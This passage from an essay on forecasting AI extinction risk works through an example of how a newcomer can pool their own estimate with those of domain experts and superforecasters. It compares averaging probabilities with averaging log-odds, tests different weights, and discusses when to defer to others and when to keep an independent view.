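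The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration come closest to being such a group, and they barely changed their estimate. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the arguments persuade nearly anyone who studies them, because the organisers had picked these people for their scepticism. A better test would be to recruit academics from unrelated fields, as one of the commenters suggests, and ask for their estimates after months of study. But the same commenter expects academics who agreed to spend their time debating AI risk to be unusually open to strange ideas, so even that group would be partly self-selected.

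## Setting the weight, with a worked case for a newcomer

A newcomer can turn the evidence on pooling, records and proxies into a number in five steps.

1. Write down your own estimate before looking up anyone else's. Name the event and the date, and split the estimate into the chance that powerful AI arrives and the chance of catastrophe if it does.
2. Collect estimates of the same event from several informed groups with different backgrounds, and average them with your own.
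3. Use the records of AI-progress forecasts to revise only the chance of arrival.
4. Shift the weights slightly towards advisers who do better on weak proxies, or leave the weights alone.
5. Repeat the calculation with other weights and another way of averaging, and see whether your decision changes.

Your own estimate has to come first, because one written after reading the experts' figures is already influenced by them. Step 2 also needs care because many published estimates are about different events, and some cover catastrophes from any cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow.

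### Averaging three estimates

Suppose a newcomer, Fay, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 30%. She looks up the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast was 3% for domain experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. These figures are four years old, but both groups answered the same precise question, so their answers are easy to combine.

The ordinary average of the three probabilities is 11.1%. The main alternative is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

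$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{and, going back,}\qquad p = \frac{e^{\ell}}{1+e^{\ell}}$$

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Domain experts | 3% | 0.031 | −3.48 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.0038 | −5.57 |
| Average | 11.1% | | −3.30 |

Log-odds of −3.30 convert back to 3.6%, less than a third of the ordinary average.

The results differ because log-odds measure changes as ratios. Going from 30% to 4.1% counts as the same size of change as going from 3% to 0.31%, since both divide the odds by ten. In the ordinary average, Fay's 30% supplies 10 of the 11.1 points, and the superforecasters' figure hardly matters. If they had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, the average probability would fall only to 11.0%, but averaging log-odds would give 0.8%.

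### Which average to use

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that if one adviser has taken account of all the evidence, the others add nothing useful, and you have no idea which adviser is the good one, your probability should be the ordinary average of theirs. Averaging log-odds can also give incoherent answers. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log-odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%.

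The other concern in the essay is unreliable advisers. A single absurdly confident denial can drag down a whole average of log-odds, because log-odds have no lower limit. One bad adviser among many can't pull an average of probabilities down far, because probabilities can't go below zero.

Commenters on the essay give examples that favour averaging log-odds. If nine people put your chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in ten, the average probability is about 1%, which would justify buying a lot of tickets. One commenter ran a simulation in which each expert stopped watching the evidence at a random time. Averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities because the more extreme estimates tended to come from experts who had seen more evidence. The same commenter says it also does better on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

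The Metaculus result is the best evidence of the three, but it comes from ordinary questions, and the two methods give nearly the same answer for moderate probabilities. For estimates of 20% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 40% and the geometric mean of odds gives 38%. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method is better when estimates range from 0.38% to 30% and nobody will know the answer for decades.

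Either average can also be wrong. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts each find independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Together, their evidence justifies 10%, which is lower than both estimates. If everyone had started at 10% and each expert's evidence had raised their estimate to 25%, the combined evidence would justify 50%.

For AI risk, whether to average log-odds or probabilities depends on how you interpret the disagreement. If the groups are all making noisy guesses at the same quantity, log-odds are the better scale, because a guess is probably about as likely to double the true odds as to halve them. If one group's way of thinking about AI is right and the others' are wrong, averaging probabilities makes more sense, and the 2023 collaboration gives some support for that interpretation. But equal weights then mean that Fay sees a one-in-three chance that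 her first guess is right and both groups are wrong, which is hard to defend.

### Testing other weights

Equal weights already favor Fay, because they treat her guess as equal in accuracy to the median of a whole group. Suppose she is as accurate as a typical individual in either group, errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, and all other errors are independent. Each group's average is then about as accurate as the average of two independent people, and the best weights are roughly 20% for Fay and 40% for each group.

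| Weight on Fay | Weight on experts | Weight on superforecasters | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.4% | 15.8% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.6% | 11.1% |
| 33% | 40% | 27% | 4.1% | 11.3% |
| 33% | 27% | 40% | 3.1% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The third and fourth rows use a 60/40 split between the two groups, which is the size of adjustment that a weak proxy can justify. The split changes the answer by about half a percentage point in either direction, far less than the averaging method or Fay's weight on herself does. Ignoring one group altogether would be a bigger change, but no proxy is good enough to justify it. With half the weight on herself and half on the experts, averaging log-odds gives 10.3%, and with the superforecasters in place of the experts it gives 3.9%.

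Suppose Fay would change career if the risk were above 5%. With equal weights, she would stay if she averaged log-odds and switch if she averaged probabilities, so more research into which group is better wouldn't help much. She should work out how much she trusts her own first guess and whether 5% is the right threshold.

### Revising for faster AI progress

Fay's 30% might combine a 75% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 with a 40% chance of extinction if it does. Recent progress has been faster than most forecasters expected, so suppose she raises the chance of arrival to 90%. If the experts and superforecasters also assumed 75%, the same change raises all three estimates by a fifth, and the equal-weight average of the log-odds goes from 3.6% to 4.4%. Even if she became certain of its arrival, the average would reach only 5.0%.

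The 2026 survey makes this step easier, because its experts gave separate figures for slow progress up to 2030 (2%) and rapid progress (10%), for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100. Leaving aside moderate progress, only one of these scenarios can happen, so here Fay should average the probabilities. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the experts' figures imply about 6%. If the progress records convince her that rapid progress is 80% likely, they imply 8.4%. (This treats the medians as if one person had given them.)

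If her 30% had been for this wider event, giving her log-odds and the experts' equal weight in the average would produce 14% in the first case and 17% in the second. The progress records change how likely each scenario is, but not the 2% or the 10%.

The definition of the event can matter more than any of this. For the same wider event, the 2022 medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Averaging those with 30% in log-odds, with equal weights, gives 9.8%, compared with 3.6% under the narrower definition.

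### How much picking the best adviser could add

Fay might still hope to do better by finding the best individual forecasters. The best proxy in the Good Judgment Project data, accuracy on similar questions, had a validity of 0.74, but its value here also depends on how well short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the proxy's validity for long-run accuracy is 0.74 × 0.5, or 0.37, and choosing the top tenth gains 1.755 × 0.37, or 0.65 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.2, the gain is 0.26 standard deviations.

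| Proxy | Validity for short-run accuracy | Gain if carry-over is 0.5 | Gain if carry-over is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Closeness to the consensus | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Use of comparison classes in writing | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Citations, at best | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the two correlations assumes that the proxy predicts long-run accuracy only through short-run accuracy, so among people with equal short-run accuracy, it doesn't help identify who is better at long-run questions. But the proxy could have a positive or negative correlation with long-run accuracy among such people. If that correlation were 0.2, the 0.65 in the first row would rise to 0.85, and if it were −0.2, the 0.65 would fall to 0.44. Knowledge of the arguments about catastrophe might have a positive correlation, because it could improve long-run estimates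 without helping anyone predict benchmark scores.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, pooling the tournament's short-run forecasts improved accuracy by about 1 standard deviation. The gain could be smaller for forecasts of catastrophe if forecasters share the same errors. But even if nobody's short-run skill carries over to those forecasts, pooling is still more accurate than choosing an adviser at random.

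### Why not trust your own estimate?

Whether Fay should move from 30% depends on how accurate she is compared with the advisers. Their lack of a track record is not by itself a reason to stay at 30%, because she has no track record either.

Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. If you trust yourself because you have certain abilities and reason carefully, then to be consistent you have to trust other people who are equally able, careful and well placed. If Fay trusts her 30% because she read widely for a month, she should trust someone who read widely for ten years at least as much.

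Ignoring an adviser requires a surprisingly strong belief about their errors. If the errors are unbiased and have a correlation of 0.5 with Fay's, the best weight on the adviser reaches zero only when the adviser's typical error is twice as large as hers. If the errors are unbiased and independent of hers, the best weight always stays above zero. A suspected bias is a good reason to lower an adviser's weight, but Fay should also check her own estimate for bias, since her 30% may come from the last book she read.

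Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, describes a tension between valuing independent thought and wanting the truth, since working alone usually isn't the best available way to reach an answer. Fay can defer to others on her probability and still study the subject, because studying improves her next estimate and helps her notice when two advisers are answering different questions.

### Signs that you are misusing deference

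- You chose an expert after seeing that they agree with you. If Fay searches for a respected researcher who says 30%, she will certainly find one, and will become more confident without having learned anything. A useful check is whether she would have included the same person if their estimate had been ten times lower.
- You counted one source twice. Suppose Fay's 30% came from a lecture, and she then adds the lecturer to her list of advisers. With equal weights on all four estimates, averaging log-odds gives 6.4% instead of 3.6%, exactly as if she had given herself half the weight.
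- You changed the weights after seeing the result. Several sets of weights are defensible, so someone who tries them all can usually justify the number they wanted. Choosing the weights in advance and then reporting the range avoids this.
- You can't say what would change the estimate. Someone who only copied a number has no way to tell whether a new finding should raise or lower it, and will have to wait for the expert to speak again.
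- You pass the pooled figure on as your own independent opinion. The next newcomer may then average it with the estimates it came from.

The last mistake mostly harms other people, so it matters more if Fay joins the field.

### When the newcomer joins a research community

Without track records, Fay loses less accuracy by keeping her own view. With the error sizes used earlier (a variance of 4 for her and a correlation of 0.5), refusing to defer raises her squared error by 3 units if she knows the adviser is far more accurate, but by only 1 if they are equally good. Her colleagues might benefit if she explores ideas they have dismissed or catches mistakes they all share.

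*The Independence Thesis*, by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, studies whether good reasoning for an individual is also good reasoning for a group. Its model is a network of scientists. In each round, every scientist chooses what to work on, such as which theory of how people form concepts to test, and sees their own results and those of their immediate colleagues. Luck affects the results, so no finite amount of data proves that one line of work is best.

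They prove that the standards of rationality for individuals and for communities can differ, although only some versions of this claim are true. In some cases the best policy for the community allows, or even requires, every member to use a method that would be irrational for someone working alone. Depending on the setting, stubborn loyalty to one theory can hold a field back or stop it from abandoning a good idea too early.

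Suppose a field has two possible safety methods, with a 60% chance that method A works and an independent 30% chance that method B does. One researcher is enough to find out whether a method works. If ten researchers each consider only their own chance of success, they should all choose A, which gives the field a 60% chance of finding a working method. If one of them switches to B, that researcher's own chance falls to 30%, but the field's rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%.

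The researcher who chooses B can still accept that A is more promising, so nobody in this example has to believe anything false. Much of the benefit of independent thinking comes from what people work on and which objections they raise. Fay can provide that benefit while using a pooled probability for her own decisions.

Claims that a real group does well because its members are irrational deserve some suspicion. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, examine a standard example, the information cascade, in which people decide one after another and can see earlier choices. After a few similar choices, it can make sense for everyone else to copy them, so the group never learns later people's private evidence. Rich and Liu argue that such cases are better understood as a problem of cooperation in the search for truth. If so, a newcomer who reveals her own evidence instead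 of copying may be cooperating sensibly, and her colleagues have no reason to welcome mere stubbornness.

### Stating two estimates

Dellsén's paper offers a way to combine the two goals. He compares experts to a doctor who gives a second opinion. The patient wants to know what this doctor concludes from the symptoms and test results, so the doctor sets the first diagnosis aside, even if it affects the doctor's own overall belief. Dellsén calls the position someone takes when speaking as an individual expert "expert acceptance". He argues that it should depend less on other people's opinions than belief does, because belief should reflect all the evidence, including those opinions.

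He argues that this independence makes agreement among experts a more reliable guide to the truth, other things being equal, and that even a little more independence helps. Experts can learn from each other's evidence and arguments and still be independent, as long as they evaluate these for themselves.

In *Value of independence between experts*, Wright (2024) replies that no purely formal argument can prove that more independent experts are more reliable, because the result depends on how the group reasons. Wright instead defends independence because a group is less likely to accept a mistake if it examines a claim from a wider range of critical viewpoints. On this account, Fay adds more if she knows something that her colleagues don't. An economist or a security engineer who joins a group of machine-learning researchers may help more than another machine-learning researcher who disagrees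 with them.

Fay could therefore publish two numbers: "My own estimate is 30%. After taking other people's views into account, it is about 4%." Anyone pooling opinions should use the 30%, because it doesn't already include the other estimates. Fay should use the 4% when she decides what to do.

Fay can never fully separate the two estimates, because after a few years in the field her "own" estimate will contain judgments that she absorbed from colleagues and can no longer trace. Reporters may quote whichever number is more dramatic, so she should always give both together and name the people she deferred to. If she is a donor whose opinion nobody will ever ask for, her independent estimate has no value to the group, and she needs only the estimate that takes other people's views into account.

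### Deferring on probabilities or on ideas

People who work on AI risk disagree about what deference is for. Some say it should mainly guide which ideas to take seriously. A researcher who opens up a new subject will make more visible mistakes than one who comments cautiously on other people's work, so ranking people by their past predictions favours those who said little. Many decisions also don't depend on the exact probability. A safety project worth funding when the risk is 90% is probably still worth funding at 45%.

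Others reply that many decisions do depend on it. If AI is 99.99% likely to cause extinction, preventing a pandemic that would otherwise have caused it makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it makes a difference in half of them, so the case for pandemic work is 5,000 times as strong. Inventing an important argument also doesn't make someone the best judge of how likely its conclusion is. Inventors can become attached to their ideas, and some people reach a conclusion early because they need less evidence than others to feel sure.

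A third approach is to defer on plans. An adviser who thinks extinction is almost certain may also think that most existing safety projects are useless. A newcomer who adopts the adviser's probability but not the pessimism about projects could fund work that neither the adviser nor the sceptics would recommend. To avoid this, Fay could ask what each adviser would do with her money or time, and give each plan a share of it. She would still have to decide how large each share should be, which is the original problem of weighting advisers.

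The first two positions suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. When Fay chooses what to read, she should give extra attention to people with original ideas, even if their forecasts are poor. Reading a weak idea takes her an afternoon, and she can evaluate it herself, which Dellsén would count as compatible with independence. When she divides a donation between AI safety and pandemic prevention, the probability matters directly, and she should use the pooled estimate. If she thinks the AI project is the better choice only when the extinction risk is above 5%, then estimates of 3.6% and 11.1% lead to opposite choices, and splitting the money is reasonable.
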